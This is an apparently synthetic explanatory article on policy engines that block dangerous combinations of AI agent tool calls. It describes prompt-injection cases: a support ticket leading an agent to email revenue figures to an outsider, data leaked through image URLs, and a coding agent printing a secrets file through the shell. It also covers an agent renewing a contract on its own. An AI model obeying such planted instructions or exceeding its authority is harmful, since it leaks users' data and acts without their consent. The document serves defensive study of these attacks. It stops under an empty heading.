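# Capability-based policy rules for AI agents: blocking dangerous combinations of actions, and what such rules miss

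## How permitted actions add up to harm

Capability-based policy rules are a security measure for AI agents, systems in which a language model chooses and carries out a series of actions. An agent can do damage by combining actions that its owner permits individually. For example, reading a private file and sending an email are both ordinary office work, but an agent that does one after the other may have leaked the file. To catch such combinations, the people who deploy an agent label each action with what it lets the agent do, then write rules that forbid certain combinations of labels. Software checks the labels accumulated so far against these rules.

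A language model by itself only produces text. It acts on the world through tools, which *The Claws in Plain Sight* (2026) defines as operations that outside software implements and makes available to the agent, such as searching a mailbox or issuing a refund. To use a tool, the model writes a tool call, which is structured output containing the tool's name and values for its arguments, such as the recipient and body of an email. The software around the model, called the harness, runs the tool and feeds the result back as text, and the model then writes its next call. *AGATE* (2026), a proposal for defending agents while they run, treats the harness as the natural place to enforce rules because every action that the model originates passes through it. However, a tool may trigger effects in a remote service that can't be observed from the harness.

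A policy engine is software outside the model that allows or denies each tool call before it runs. Some engines can also hold a call until a person approves it. Being outside the model matters because the model may not follow restrictions that a developer writes into its instructions. In a synthetic benchmark, *The Claws in Plain Sight* recorded violations of an explicit policy in 40 of 90 restricted sessions. Gee Rittenhouse of Amazon Web Services and Eric Johnson of the SANS Institute write that "the model is never the control" in their guidance for companies, summarised in Help Net Security's *Your AI agent's system prompt is not a security control*.

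The rules a policy engine can enforce depend on how much past activity it records. The simplest engines perform a per-call check, which examines only the current tool call. Others record what happens over a period of agent activity, called a session.

Per-call checks suit conventional software fairly well because a developer has fixed its path in advance, but an agent picks its own steps. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) gives an example that requires no attacker, in which an agent processing invoices notices that a document-signing subscription is about to lapse and tries to renew it so that the work can continue. The vendor and the amount may both be within limits, yet nobody asked the agent to enter into a contract.

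### Prompt injection

Attackers make the problem much worse. In a prompt injection, an attacker plants instructions in content that the agent reads, and the agent follows them. *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025) traces this to how language models take in text. Everything the model receives, from its user's request to the contents of a web page, is combined into one sequence of tokens (the fragments of text a model processes), so the model cannot reliably rank instructions by where they came from.

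Simon Willison, the programmer who coined the term "prompt injection", named it after SQL injection, an attack in which a database executes text that a visitor typed into a web form. He distinguishes it from jailbreaking, in which a user talks a model into breaking its own rules. Prompt injection exposes the agent's own user to theft, but developers who confuse it with jailbreaking tend to dismiss it as an embarrassment for the model vendor.

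The UK's National Cyber Security Centre warned in December 2025 that prompt injection may never have a dependable fix like the one for SQL injection, and that defenders may have to settle for making it rarer or less harmful, according to Help Net Security's *"Context bombs" can frustrate AI-driven attacks* (2026). The record of filters and special training supports some pessimism. Willison (2025), in *Prompt injection*, describes a test in which 14 researchers, some of them from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, attacked 12 published defences, repeatedly adjusting their attacks. They got past most of the 12 more than 90% of the time. The developers of most of those defences had reported attack success rates near zero.

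Newer results are better but not conclusive. Help Net Security's *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (2026) describes an experiment that retrained small models on a wider variety of attacks. Off-the-shelf injections then succeeded in less than half a percent of attempts, but attackers who rewrote their injections over around 250 tries still succeeded on up to 10% of 40 tasks. The researchers had picked those tasks because simple attacks worked on them when the model had no protection.

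Anthropic commissioned an outside test of its coding agent in "auto mode", where automated checks replace most requests for human approval. None of 720 attack attempts against three Anthropic models succeeded. Willison (2026), in *30 posts tagged "lethal-trifecta"*, wants independent confirmation and doubts that auto mode could stop an attack in which a project's test instructions tell the agent to run a malicious package. A cautious deployer would therefore plan for an occasional successful prompt injection and ask what the agent could do next.

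### A support ticket that leaks revenue figures

Sinha, Pamulapati and Khawaja, in *Innocent until combined*, a post on the Databricks company blog, work through an example with a customer-support agent. They wrote it to demonstrate their own product, a policy that denies the last step of the attack, so the account is the makers' own. The agent has three tools:

- `read_ticket` reads a customer's support ticket.
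- `read_internal_doc` reads private company documents.
- `send_email` replies to the customer.

An employee asks the agent to read ticket 4417, do what it asks, and email the customer a status update. The attacker has no access to the agent and only files the ticket, which contains a note written to look like routine account handling. According to the note, every renewal requires the agent to pull the latest figures from an internal document on third-quarter revenue, send the customer an update, and send a copy of the figures to a "records mailbox" at an outside address. When Sinha and colleagues ran the agent with no policy attached, it did all of this.

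A per-call check approves every step on the way.

| Step | Tool call | What a per-call check tests | Verdict | What the agent has done by then |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | `read_ticket`, ticket 4417 | May this agent read tickets? | Allow | Read text that an outsider wrote |
| 2 | `read_internal_doc`, third-quarter revenue | May this agent read internal documents? | Allow | Also read confidential figures |
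| 3 | `send_email`, to the outside mailbox | May this agent send email? | Allow | Also sent the figures out |

A per-call check has no access to the last column. The email was wrong in itself, since it sent confidential revenue figures to a stranger, so Sinha and colleagues overstate slightly when they conclude that no single action was wrong. But a number in the body of an email doesn't show where it came from, and the facts that make this email a leak are all in the two earlier calls.

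Stricter rules on individual calls would only partly solve the problem. A rule limiting `send_email` to the address of the customer who opened the ticket would have stopped this particular message. But the attacker opened the ticket, so they could still receive the same figures in the ordinary status update. Another rule could block the agent from reading revenue documents, which is sensible if support staff never need them. But the agent has to read some internal documents to do its job, and it could be tricked into sending any document it is allowed to read.

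Per-call checks work better when an attack needs a tool that the task does not. *ToolFence* (2026), a system that ties an agent's permissions to its user's request, describes a user who wants a summary of a Slack conversation. One message contains an instruction to find a private document on a cloud drive and send it to an external address. The summary requires neither the drive tool nor the sending tool, so the system can easily refuse both calls. In the support case, however, the attack uses exactly the tools that the job requires. Rittenhouse and Johnson seem to recognise both the value and the limits of per-call checks. They call default deny, or blocking everything that no rule expressly allows, the most critical pattern for securing agents at the level of the tool call. They also advise against giving any one component private data, untrusted content and outside communication together.

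The support example was staged, and the employee's request to "do what it asks" makes the attacker's work easier. Researchers have found the same pattern in commercial products. In 2025, as Willison recounts in his running notes, Sasi Levi and Noma Security showed that an outsider could plant instructions in a web form that feeds sales leads into Salesforce. When an employee later asked Salesforce's agent about the lead this created, the agent collected other leads' email addresses and put them into the web address of an image. Loading the image sent the email addresses to a server the researchers controlled. Salesforce has since restricted the links its agent can generate.

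*Local Allow, Global Deny* (2026) uses the term "compositional authorization failure" for cases in which individually permitted actions together violate a policy that applies to them as a whole. The definition does not require an attacker. *Securing Multi-Tool AI Agent Chains With Dynamic, Real-Time Compositional Policies* (2026) goes further and treats the agent itself as an untrusted caller whose choice of tools nobody can predict at the start of a session.

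### The lethal trifecta and the Agents Rule of Two

Willison described the pattern behind the support-ticket leak in June 2025 and called it the lethal trifecta. An agent is open to data theft if it combines

- access to private data,
- exposure to untrusted content, meaning any route by which an attacker's text or images can reach the model, and
- the ability to communicate externally in a way that could carry data out.

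The last item includes even loading an image or showing the user a link to click, because either can pass data to whoever runs the server at the other end. A single tool can supply all three items. Willison's example is a connector for the code-hosting site GitHub that could read public issues that anyone may file, read private repositories, and publish changes that exposed what it had read.

He recommends removing one of the three. He doesn't trust products that claim to filter out 95% of attacks, because an attacker will keep looking for the other 5%. Outbound communication is usually the easiest to give up. OpenAI took this approach with Lockdown Mode, a ChatGPT setting that limits outbound network requests but isn't designed to keep injections out of the content the model processes.

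Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) turned the idea into a design rule four months later. It lists these properties:

- [A] the agent can process untrustworthy inputs;
- [B] the agent can access sensitive systems or private data;
- [C] the agent can change state or communicate externally.

Until researchers can reliably detect and refuse prompt injections, an agent should have at most two of these three properties within a session. Meta defines a new session as one that starts with a fresh context window, which contains none of the earlier text. If a task needs all three properties in one session, a person must approve the agent's actions, or another reliable check must validate them.

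Meta illustrates this with an email assistant. The developer can remove [A] by admitting only messages from trusted senders, and can remove [B] by running the assistant in a test environment without real data. The developer can restrict [C] by letting the assistant write only to trusted recipients or by having a person check each draft. An agent's configuration may also change during a session. For example, the agent could browse the web first, then lose its ability to communicate when it gains access to internal systems.

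Meta's Rule of Two resembles the trifecta, which Meta credits as an inspiration, but it covers different harms. The trifecta concerns only stolen data. If an agent reads a malicious web page and then deletes a production database, the trifecta does not apply, because nothing private has left the company. Under the Rule of Two, that agent has all three properties, [A], [B] and [C]. Willison tells users never to combine the trifecta's three elements, while Meta counts properties per session and accepts all three under supervision.

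That supervision may be weaker than it sounds. Meta itself warns that users may confirm a warning without reading it. In the study that Anthropic published alongside its auto-mode results, 1,053 paid testers were each asked to approve one clearly dangerous command among routine requests, and only 13.6% refused. Anthropic was promoting an automated alternative and so had an interest in that result, but the figure is low enough to count against any design that relies on frequent approvals.

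Willison welcomed the Rule of Two because it covers changes of state, but he objected that Meta's diagram marked the combination of [A] and [C] as "safe". He pointed out that an agent which reads hostile input and can change things may do harm without access to private data. Mick Ayzenberg, a security researcher at Meta, replied that [B] includes every sensitive system, so an agent without [B] can only change things that don't matter to its user's security. Meta also replaced "safe" with "lower risk" in the diagram. Ayzenberg's reply answers the objection, but it requires someone to decide in advance which systems are sensitive.

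Security writers disagree about which combinations of capabilities are dangerous. In TechTarget's *The agentic AI 'lethal trifecta'*, the analyst John Burke notes that different specialists choose different trios, and he sees no reason to stop at three. He reports other candidates, including the ability to reconfigure other company systems, pursuing long-term goals without renewed human confirmation, and speed. Some of these are easy to tag on a particular tool call, but speed and persistence describe how an agent behaves over many calls, so a tag on one action cannot express them.

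### Three meanings of "capability"

Writers on agent security use the word "capability" in several senses. In the sense that matters most for combination rules, a capability is a label, such as "reads private data", that describes what an action lets the agent do. The label grants no permissions and has an effect only when a rule refers to it.

In older computer security usage, a capability is an unforgeable token that allows whoever holds it, and no one else, to take one specific action. OpenAI recommends something close to this when it advises companies to exchange a token that covers a whole task for short-lived credentials, each meant for a specific resource and action. The "capabilities" in *ToolFence* are also close to this sense, since they are pieces of authority that the system derives from the user's request.

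AI developers mostly use "capability" in a third sense, to mean what a model is able to do, such as write working code or find a flaw in a program. A capable model can get around careless labelling. Willison reports that the security firm PromptArmor planted instructions in a web page that Google's coding tool Antigravity would read. The tool's file-reading functions would not open a file of passwords and keys, so the model printed the file with a general-purpose system command instead. A "reads private data" label on the file-reading functions alone would not have covered this route.

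A defence that uses capability labels has three parts. The capability vocabulary is the fixed list of labels used to write the rules. Selector rules match tool calls by their labels or other features and assign each a decision, such as allow, deny or ask a person. Correlation checks determine whether the current tool call, together with earlier ones in the session, would complete a forbidden combination.

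## Capability vocabularies: naming what an action can do

To use a capability vocabulary, a policy engine needs a mapping from each tool call to a set of labels. Write V for the vocabulary and λ(c) for the labels of a call c. Then λ(c) is a subset of V, possibly an empty one, and after k calls the session has collected

L = λ(c₁) ∪ λ(c₂) ∪ … ∪ λ(cₖ).

The policy engine compares L with the forbidden combinations. In the support-ticket attack, `read_ticket` adds "untrusted input", `read_internal_doc` adds "private data", and `send_email` adds "external communication", which completes the lethal trifecta.

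A rule based on capability labels treats two actions the same if they have the same labels. Many systems simplify labeling by ignoring a call's arguments, so `send_email` gets the same labels whether the recipient is a colleague or a stranger.

### Three properties, 29 labels and a hierarchy

Bernstein is software that launches and coordinates coding agents. Its *Tool capability matrix and the lethal-trifecta check* describes a vocabulary of just three yes-or-no properties, one for each element of the lethal trifecta: private data, untrusted input and external communication.

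People write these labels by hand in configuration files. Before an agent starts, the software combines the labels of all its tools and refuses to launch it if all three are present. Three properties allow eight different label sets and the policy forbids only one of them, so a single rule is enough. These are some of the default entries in Bernstein's *Lethal-trifecta security model*:

| Tool | Private data | Untrusted input | External communication |
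|---|---|---|---|
| `fs.read` (read a file) | yes | no | no |
| `web.search` | no | yes | yes |
| `git.push` (upload code) | no | no | yes |
| `shell.exec` (run a command) | yes | no | yes |

*Behavioral Integrity Verification for AI Agent Skills* (Wu, Li and Liu, 2026) presents a much larger vocabulary, with 29 labels in seven categories. The three researchers work at the security company Palo Alto Networks and built the vocabulary to inspect skills, which are packages of code, settings and written instructions that extend an agent.

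| Category | Labels |
|---|---|
| Network (4) | outbound HTTP, outbound socket, inbound, download and execute |
| Filesystem (7) | read project files, read sensitive files, read the home folder, write, write sensitive files, list, delete |
| Process execution (4) | run a process, run a shell, evaluate code, evaluate code dynamically |
| Environment (3) | read specific, bulk or sensitive environment variables |
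| Encoding (3) | base64, cryptography, compression |
| Credential (3) | read, create, transmit |
| Instruction-level (5) | override instructions, conceal, hijack identity, execute silently, instruct the agent to exfiltrate |

Unlike Bernstein's labels, this list separates reading a project's own files from reading sensitive ones. But none of its 29 labels corresponds directly to "untrusted input", so a policy author would have to add one to express the lethal trifecta. Wu and colleagues chose their labels for judging packages before installation, so a deployer who uses the list for another purpose may find it too detailed in some areas and not detailed enough in others.

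The registry in the AEGIS Initiative's *RFC-0003* (2026), a specification for governing AI agents, arranges capabilities in a hierarchy. Dots in each name mark the levels, so `telemetry.*` is the parent of `telemetry.query`, which is the parent of `telemetry.query.raw`. Each entry names a capability and specifies who may use it, in which environments, and within what limits. The specification's example lets security analysts and incident responders run `telemetry.query` in staging and production, with at most 500 results.

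A child capability inherits its parent's limits. It can override them, but only to tighten them, because the stricter limit applies when the two conflict. If `telemetry.query.raw` set a limit of 1,000 results, the parent's limit of 500 would still apply. If it listed production and development as its environments, it would run only in production, the one environment on both lists. A child also cannot allow anything its parent denies.

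The designers considered a flat list and rejected it because someone would have to specify every capability in full, and changing many at once would be hard. Their hierarchy also has a drawback, because each capability may have only one parent. The AEGIS Initiative's *AEGIS AIAM-1* (2026), a draft extension, uses `network.send` and `email.send` as examples. Both can send data out of a company, but they sit on different branches. A rule against sending data out therefore has to name both, plus every other outgoing channel that someone later registers. Bernstein's flat properties handle this case better, because both tools would have the property "external communication".

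### The cost of detail

Each new label adds to the combinations that somebody has to judge. A vocabulary of n labels has n(n−1)/2 pairs and n(n−1)(n−2)/6 triples.

| Labels | Pairs | Triples | All combinations of two or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| 8 | 28 | 56 | 247 |
| 29 | 406 | 3,654 | 536,870,882 |

The SkillReact study of dangerous combinations uses eight labels. A reviewer who spent five minutes on each pair and triple of those labels could check them all in a working day. With 29 labels, the same review would take about 340 hours. Order can also matter, since reading a secret and then sending a message differs from sending the message first. Counting each order separately doubles the number of pairs and multiplies the number of triples by six.

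Nobody has to write a rule for each combination, since most are harmless. But someone must decide which ones are harmless, or leave them unexamined. Wu and colleagues did not go through all 4,060 pairs and triples. They looked for patterns in a sample of skills and settled on four:

- sensitive data that a skill reads, encodes and sends over the network;
- a file that a skill downloads, writes to disk and executes;
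- encoded text that a skill unpacks and runs as code;
- undeclared copying from one file to another, or from a file to the network.

A hierarchy can reduce the work by leaving fewer combinations to consider. If rules referred only to the seven categories in the 29-label list, there would be 21 pairs and 35 triples. But a rule about "Filesystem" treats reading a project file the same as deleting one, and a rule about pairs of categories cannot express a danger within a single category.

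### What a coarse label loses

Bernstein labels both `web.search` and `git.push` "external communication". The label is accurate for both, because even a search sends a query to somebody else's server, and a hijacked agent could put a password in it. But a search normally reveals a few words, while `git.push` can upload a whole codebase.

Suppose a company wants its agent to read private code and search the web for error messages, but never to publish the code. If the search and upload tools share the label "external communication", the company can either forbid combining it with "private data", which blocks the searches, or permit the combination, which allows the agent to upload the code. The company needs separate labels for sending a short query to a fixed provider and for uploading content to a destination the agent chooses. An attacker could still leak a secret slowly through search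 queries, but the company would be accepting that small risk to keep the agent usable.

The same problem occurs in the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a widely used standard through which agents find and call tools on other people's servers. Its `openWorldHint` label marks a tool that deals with outside entities, but doesn't record whether data comes in or goes out. MCP Blog (2026) describes a proposed label, `egressHint`, that would mark only tools that can send data out.

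A longer list does not automatically fix this. One of the 29 labels, "outbound HTTP", covers both downloading a public page and uploading a private file. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis does not record the destination, so a skill contacting its own service looks the same as one contacting any other host.

### Who assigns the labels

The developer who deploys an agent knows best which data is private and which servers are trustworthy, but labelling by hand is slow. Willison (2025), in *MCP Colors*, describes Tim Kellogg's scheme, which has only two labels: red for tools that expose the agent to untrusted instructions, and blue for critical actions that an attacker must not trigger. Kellogg still calls the labelling a chore, because someone has to go through every tool and every data input.

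Hand labelling also produces mistakes, even with a short list. Bernstein's threat description lists a README file from a downloaded software package as untrusted input, but `fs.read`, the tool that would read the file, is labelled only "private data". An agent with only `fs.read` and `shell.exec` would therefore lack the "untrusted input" label, and the check would let it start. It could then read planted instructions in the README and use the shell to send a secret to the attacker.

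Tool authors could label their own tools, since they know what the code does. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) gives them four optional hints, which say whether a tool only reads, whether its changes are destructive, whether repeating a call is safe, and whether it interacts with outside entities. Its maintainers warn that an untrusted server can claim its tool is read-only "and delete your files anyway" (Model Context Protocol, 2026). They advise treating hints from such servers as information only, and relying on network controls and sandboxes for firm guarantees.

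Many tools have no hints. Trofimov and Novikov (2026), in *When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail*, examined 98,291 tools on remote servers in the official MCP registry and found no hints on 26.0% of them. That share rises to 47.2% when one publisher is excluded, which supplied 45% of the tools and set all four hints on every one. *What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains* (2026) reports that 58.8% of the 2,766 tools in a random sample of 195 servers had no hints. Each server in that sample had hints on either all of its tools or none.

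Honest tool authors can also leave effects out. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Description-Code Inconsistency in Real-world MCP Servers*, compared the descriptions and code of tools on 2,214 servers. Of 19,200 tools, 9.93% had descriptions that did not match their code, and a further 11.3% had no description. In one illustrative example, a weather tool also saves the city the user asked about, updates the user's profile and reports the query to an analytics service. Labels based on its description would omit all three effects. However, most of the mismatches were less relevant to capability labels. In the most common kind, which made up 35.4% of mismatches, the description overstated what the code could do.

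*Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (2026) proposes that MCP require structured labels instead of optional hints. A policy engine could then stop data marked private from reaching any tool marked as writing externally. The paper concedes that in an open market, someone would have to certify the labels, or companies would have to use only trusted vendors.

A scanner searches source code for known patterns, so it does not depend on the author's honesty, but it can only label tools it recognises. *When Neither Side Confirms* (2026) describes an audit in which human reviewers identified 319 destructive tools. The scanner found 188 of them in the code and flagged 54 as destructive, or 17% of the 319. Developers had often registered the missed tools through a software framework or generated them from tables, so the scanner's patterns did not match them.

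Language models handle unfamiliar wording better than keyword matching does. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had Claude Sonnet 5 label tools from their names, descriptions and input formats, and compared its labels with those that three people had assigned independently. On 100 tools that Yan had not used to refine the instructions, the model's full set of action labels exactly matched the people's for 69.0% of tools, and its main action matched for 90.0%. Across the full collection of 120 tools, the model got the exact set right for 72.5%, compared with 43.3% for keyword matching.

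Yan then simulated a user who forbids one kind of action. The model's labels let through 14% of the tools that the rule should have stopped. When Yan repeated the labelling ten times, five of ten difficult tools received different action labels across runs, while the labels for ten clear tools never changed. Yan deliberately included ambiguous and high-stakes tools, so the error rate on ordinary tools may be lower. But the test included no deceptive descriptions, and an attacker could write one containing a prompt injection aimed at the labelling model. Yan concludes that the labeller is not reliable enough to be a security boundary on its own.

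These errors matter more for combinations than for single actions. Suppose an agent has one tool for each part of the trifecta, and a labeller misses each relevant label 14% of the time, independently. The check would detect the complete trifecta only 0.86³, or about 64%, of the time.

Good results for a policy engine can hide this weakness. *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* (Ji, Wu et al., 2026) reports that no attack succeeded in benchmark tests of SEAgent, a system that labels every tool in advance. The paper assumes that the tools come from a trusted source, so the tests leave out most of the labelling problem.

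### Comparing declared with actual behaviour

Wu and colleagues use their 29 labels to test whether a skill does what it declares. For each skill they build a declared set D, from its description and settings, and an actual set A, from its code and instructions. Two kinds of mismatch can follow:

- A \ D contains capabilities that the skill has but does not declare.
- D \ A contains capabilities that it declares but never uses.

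An undeclared capability can make a combination rule miss a danger, while an unused one can make it block harmless work.

The researchers built both sets using conventional programs and Claude Opus 4.6. A parser read the structured settings, code analysers looked for operations such as network requests, and the model read the prose. The model had to quote a supporting passage for each capability it reported, and a filter discarded the 5.7% of its claims whose quotations did not match the source.

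The researchers applied this method to 49,943 skills from the OpenClaw registry and found 250,706 mismatches. They report that 80.0% of skills had at least one mismatch, or 91.0% if mismatches that fitted none of their clusters are included. Almost half of the mismatches were capabilities that a skill declared but did not use, so neither percentage means that most skills hide something.

A classifier labelled the likely cause of 163,754 mismatches as oversight in 81.1% of cases and malice in 18.9%. The oversight cases include about 8,000 that the classifier found ambiguous. Nobody checked these labels against human judgement, so the split is only a rough indication.

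The capability claims have better support. Two people examined 150 mismatches and reached a definite answer on 122. The evidence supported the claim in 87.7% to 97.5% of those. The range reflects 12 cases in which the two people agreed about what the skill did but chose different labels for it. A vocabulary with many neighbouring labels makes this kind of disagreement more likely, and a rule that names one label will miss an action that a labeller has filed under another. Two AI models that the researchers had not used to build the sets upheld a smaller share, 61.1%, of the capability claims they checked in a separate sample.

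One skill in the study was described as a tool for editing presentations and declared that it would read, write and list files. But a line in one of its scripts decoded some text and ran it as code, which gave an outsider remote control of the computer. Claude Opus 4.6 reviewed the whole skill and classified it as safe. The structured evidence listed two undeclared capabilities, base64 encoding and code evaluation, and a fixed rule about that combination overrode the model's verdict.

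The full system caught 64% of 44 real-world malicious skills, compared with 32% for the same model when given each skill without the structured evidence. Its overall F1 score, which combines missed cases and false alarms, was much higher at 0.949, but 360 of the 404 malicious skills in that test were synthetic. The method examines the package without running it, so it can miss behaviour that the code assembles while running. It also cannot detect a capability that has no label in the vocabulary.

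### A shell

A shell is a tool that runs any command the agent types. *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents* (2026) quotes a shell tool's description, which lists its side effects as "anything the command does". Any label based only on the tool's name is therefore either too broad or wrong. Bernstein's entry for `shell.exec` omits "untrusted input", although a shell command can download a web page.

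Giving the shell every label is safe but not very informative. Bernstein gives all three labels to 16 of the 19 complete coding agents it can launch. Applied literally, the trifecta rule would block all 16 from starting, so the documentation advises operators to restrict each agent's tools and credentials first.

Another option is to label each command by reading its text. The shell tool's description lists commands that run without a person's approval, including `git status`, which reports changes to a project, and `cat`, which prints a file. Both normally only read data. But the file that `cat` prints may contain passwords, so a labeller has to check the filename as well as the command.

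Settings stored inside a project can make even `git status` run another program. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (2026) gives four conditions that a version-control command must meet to count as read-only. One is that no option redirects the command to a different folder or configuration. The paper's general principle is that a command may run without approval only if the policy engine reads every character exactly as the shell will. It acknowledges that its own harness does not yet achieve this. Commands hidden in variables, or in code that another program interprets, still get past the policy engine.

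A deployer can avoid having to label a shell by giving the agent narrow tools instead. *Is Bash All You Need?* (2026) contrasts a shell with a catalogue of such tools, each authorised by the deployer. A tool that only runs a project's tests is easier to label than a shell, although the tests are themselves code and may do other things. Without a shell, the agent can no longer carry out steps that nobody provided a tool for.

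### A tool that changes after labelling

A correct label can become wrong when the tool behind it changes. In a "rug pull", a provider offers a harmless tool, waits for users to approve it, and then changes what it does. *MCP-38* (2026), a catalogue of threats to MCP systems, warns that current clients do not alert users when a tool's definition changes. *Same Name, Different Server* (2026) reports that the MCP registry keeps no versions of tool definitions, so nobody can detect such a change from its data.

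The obvious remedy is to store a fingerprint of the definition with each label and discard the label when the fingerprint changes. *Registry Descriptions Go Stale Unevenly* (2026) recommends a version of this. It also recommends regularly rechecking every tool, because rechecking only those that have changed before misses too many.

A fingerprint of the definition does not cover code on a remote server, which the provider can change without touching the description. *ProbeID* (2026) reports an experiment that sent identical test calls to tools on 16 servers over 77 days. Seven tools began giving different answers, though no server's recorded version number changed. A different answer does not necessarily mean a new capability, but an unchanged version number is poor evidence that the tool is unchanged. In a separate simulated rug pull, checking tools this way reduced the share of corrupted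 calls from 6.3% to 1.7%.

### A tool with no label

A policy engine needs a default for unlabelled tools. If it treats a missing label as "no capability", the least-examined tools face the fewest restrictions. Bernstein instead gives an unknown tool all three labels. AEGIS Initiative requires a rule, ahead of all others, that denies any capability missing from the registry. By default, MCP treats a tool without hints as destructive and open to the outside world, but client programs differ in how strictly they apply this default.

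The cautious default protects against missing labels, but it can also block harmless tools. Bernstein treats an unlabelled tool as completing the trifecta by itself, so adding an unlabelled calculator would stop an agent from starting. Between a quarter and three-fifths of MCP tools lack hints, so an operator who connects several servers would often meet such refusals. Bernstein therefore recommends only issuing warnings while an operator is setting up unfamiliar tools, and enforcing the rule fully in production.

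The default applies only to tools missing from the list. Bernstein accepts an explicitly declared empty set of labels, so an operator tired of refusals can end them by declaring that a tool has no capabilities.

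## Selector rules: choosing which actions a rule covers

Besides capability labels, a selector rule can test who is acting, the action, the resource, and the argument values. If a rule omits one of these conditions, it covers any value for that condition.

A company might write this rule in plain English: "John may process refunds through the refund gateway if the amount is less than $500." Amazon Bedrock AgentCore, a service from Amazon Web Services (AWS) for running agents, uses a formal language called Cedar. AWS developed Cedar for writing permissions and released it as open source. Based on an example in AWS's *Understanding Cedar policies*, with the gateway's identifier shortened, the same rule is:

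```
permit(
  principal is AgentCore::OAuthUser,
  action == AgentCore::Action::"RefundTool___process_refund",
  resource == AgentCore::Gateway::"refund-gateway"
)
when {
  principal.hasTag("username") &&
  principal.getTag("username") == "John" &&
  context.input.amount < 500
};
```

| Part of the rule | In this example |
|---|---|
| Who is acting (`principal`) | A logged-in user named John |
| Which action | The tool `process_refund` |
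| Which resource | The refund gateway |
| Which argument values | An amount below 500 |
| Decision | `permit` |

The resource in an AgentCore rule is always a gateway, the checkpoint between an agent and its tools, so a rule that protects a particular file or account has to test the tool's arguments.

The username comes from John's login token, which the model cannot alter, but the model fills in the amount. The rule therefore guarantees that a refund is below $500, but not that the customer is owed one. AWS describes the limit as "$500 or less", but the rule's condition, `< 500`, refuses a refund of exactly $500. A logic checker would not detect this error, since both versions are valid rules.

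### Selecting by name or by label

Suppose a company runs a research agent that should never contact outsiders. The company allows every tool that no rule blocks, and the agent's only messaging tool is `send_email`. Either a rule that blocks `send_email` by name or a rule that blocks tools labeled "external communication" would stop the agent from sending email. Then someone adds `post_message`, which writes to chat channels the company shares with its customers.

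| Tool | Label | Rule naming `send_email` | Rule selecting "external communication" |
|---|---|---|---|
| `send_email` | external communication | Blocked | Blocked |
| `post_message`, after labelling | external communication | Allowed | Blocked |
| `post_message`, before labelling | none | Allowed | Allowed |
| `web_search` | external communication | Allowed | Blocked |

The rule that names `send_email` misses the new tool until someone remembers to edit the rule. The label rule covers `post_message` as soon as it has the right label, so the person adding the tool does not have to know which rules exist. But the label rule also stops the agent from searching the web, which is a serious problem for a research agent. The company could exempt `web_search` by name, or split the label.

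AgentCore rules select actions by name. According to AWS's *Schema constraints*, each tool becomes its own action, all tools belong to one built-in group, and policy authors cannot define new entity types. The schema has no built-in category for tools that send data out, so a rule about outgoing messages has to name each messaging tool.

OpenClaw's *Policy* describes how the agent platform groups tools, such as `group:fs` for tools that change files and `group:runtime` for tools that run commands. An administrator can require an agent's settings to deny a whole group, but this feature only reports settings that break the requirements and does not block tool calls itself.

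The broadest selector covers every action. AWS's *Common policy patterns* includes the rule `forbid(principal, action, resource);`, which blocks every tool call through a gateway. AWS recommends it for emergencies and maintenance.

### When rules disagree

Two rules can match the same call and give different decisions. Some policy engines read the rules from top to bottom and apply the first one that matches, as network firewalls often do. Cedar instead lets any matching `forbid` override every matching `permit`, whatever their order. A third method is to apply the most severe decision among all matching rules.

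AWS's *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows* gives an example in which one rule permits refunds under $100 for Gold customers and another forbids refunds under $500 for Gold and Platinum customers. If a Gold customer requests an $80 refund, both rules match.

| Method | `permit` listed first | `forbid` listed first |
|---|---|---|
| First match | Allow | Deny |
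| Deny overrides allow | Deny | Deny |
| Highest severity | Deny | Deny |

First match makes exceptions easy, because an author can put a narrow rule above a broad one. But moving or inserting a rule can change decisions elsewhere in the list. In Cedar, order has no effect, but an exception to a `forbid` rule has to go in an `unless` clause within that rule. The clause only stops the `forbid` from applying, so the call still needs a matching `permit`.

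In the refund example, the `permit` rule has no effect because the `forbid` rule covers every refund it would allow. AWS uses automated reasoning to find such mistakes, translating the rules into mathematical formulas and checking how they interact. If it finds an error when a developer attaches the rules to a gateway, the operation fails with an explanation. The same analysis detects rules that can never apply, such as one requiring a customer to be both Gold and Platinum, and rules that always apply, such as one permitting orders of at least 100 items or fewer than 100.

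The analysis can also compare two versions of a rule set. AWS's example starts with a bulk discount that excludes limited-edition products. An author changes the exclusion to apply only to orders of more than 200 items. The added condition narrows the exclusion, even though it looks stricter, so an order of 73 limited-edition items now gets the discount. The comparison shows that the new rules are more permissive, but someone still has to decide whether that was intended.

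Choosing the highest severity is useful when a policy engine has more than two possible decisions. *AgentTrust* (Yang, 2026) describes a tool that can allow an action, warn about it, block it or send it for review. If one rule's decision is "warn" and another's is "block", the tool blocks the action. OpenClaw prevents some conflicts. If two rules for the same agent set the same field, it rejects the later rule unless that rule is at least as strict as the earlier one.

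### When no rule matches

AgentCore uses default deny. AWS's *Policy authoring guide* notes that a policy engine with no rules denies everything. In the research-agent example, AgentCore would block `post_message` until a `permit` rule covered it. It would also leave the tool out of the list it shows the agent, because it hides tools that its rules would always deny.

Explicit `forbid` rules are still useful under default deny. AWS points out that an existing `forbid` rule will continue to block the actions it names even if a colleague later writes a `permit` rule that is too broad. But default deny on individual calls does not stop harmful combinations of permitted calls. To set conditions on earlier events in a session, AgentCore users write rules in Dogwood, an extension of Cedar.

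AgentTrust, by contrast, allows an action by default if no rule matches and its analyser finds nothing suspicious. An operator can change this default to "review". Allowing unknown actions is convenient for coding agents, which run too many kinds of harmless command to list, but it lets a dangerous command through if nobody wrote a rule for it and the analyser misses it. If the checking software crashes or a language model it consults is unreachable, AgentTrust sends the action for review.

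A forgotten rule in AgentCore therefore prevents the agent from doing part of its job, and somebody will probably complain. In AgentTrust, the agent keeps working, and the gap may go unnoticed until it causes harm.

### AgentTrust: selecting by the text of a command

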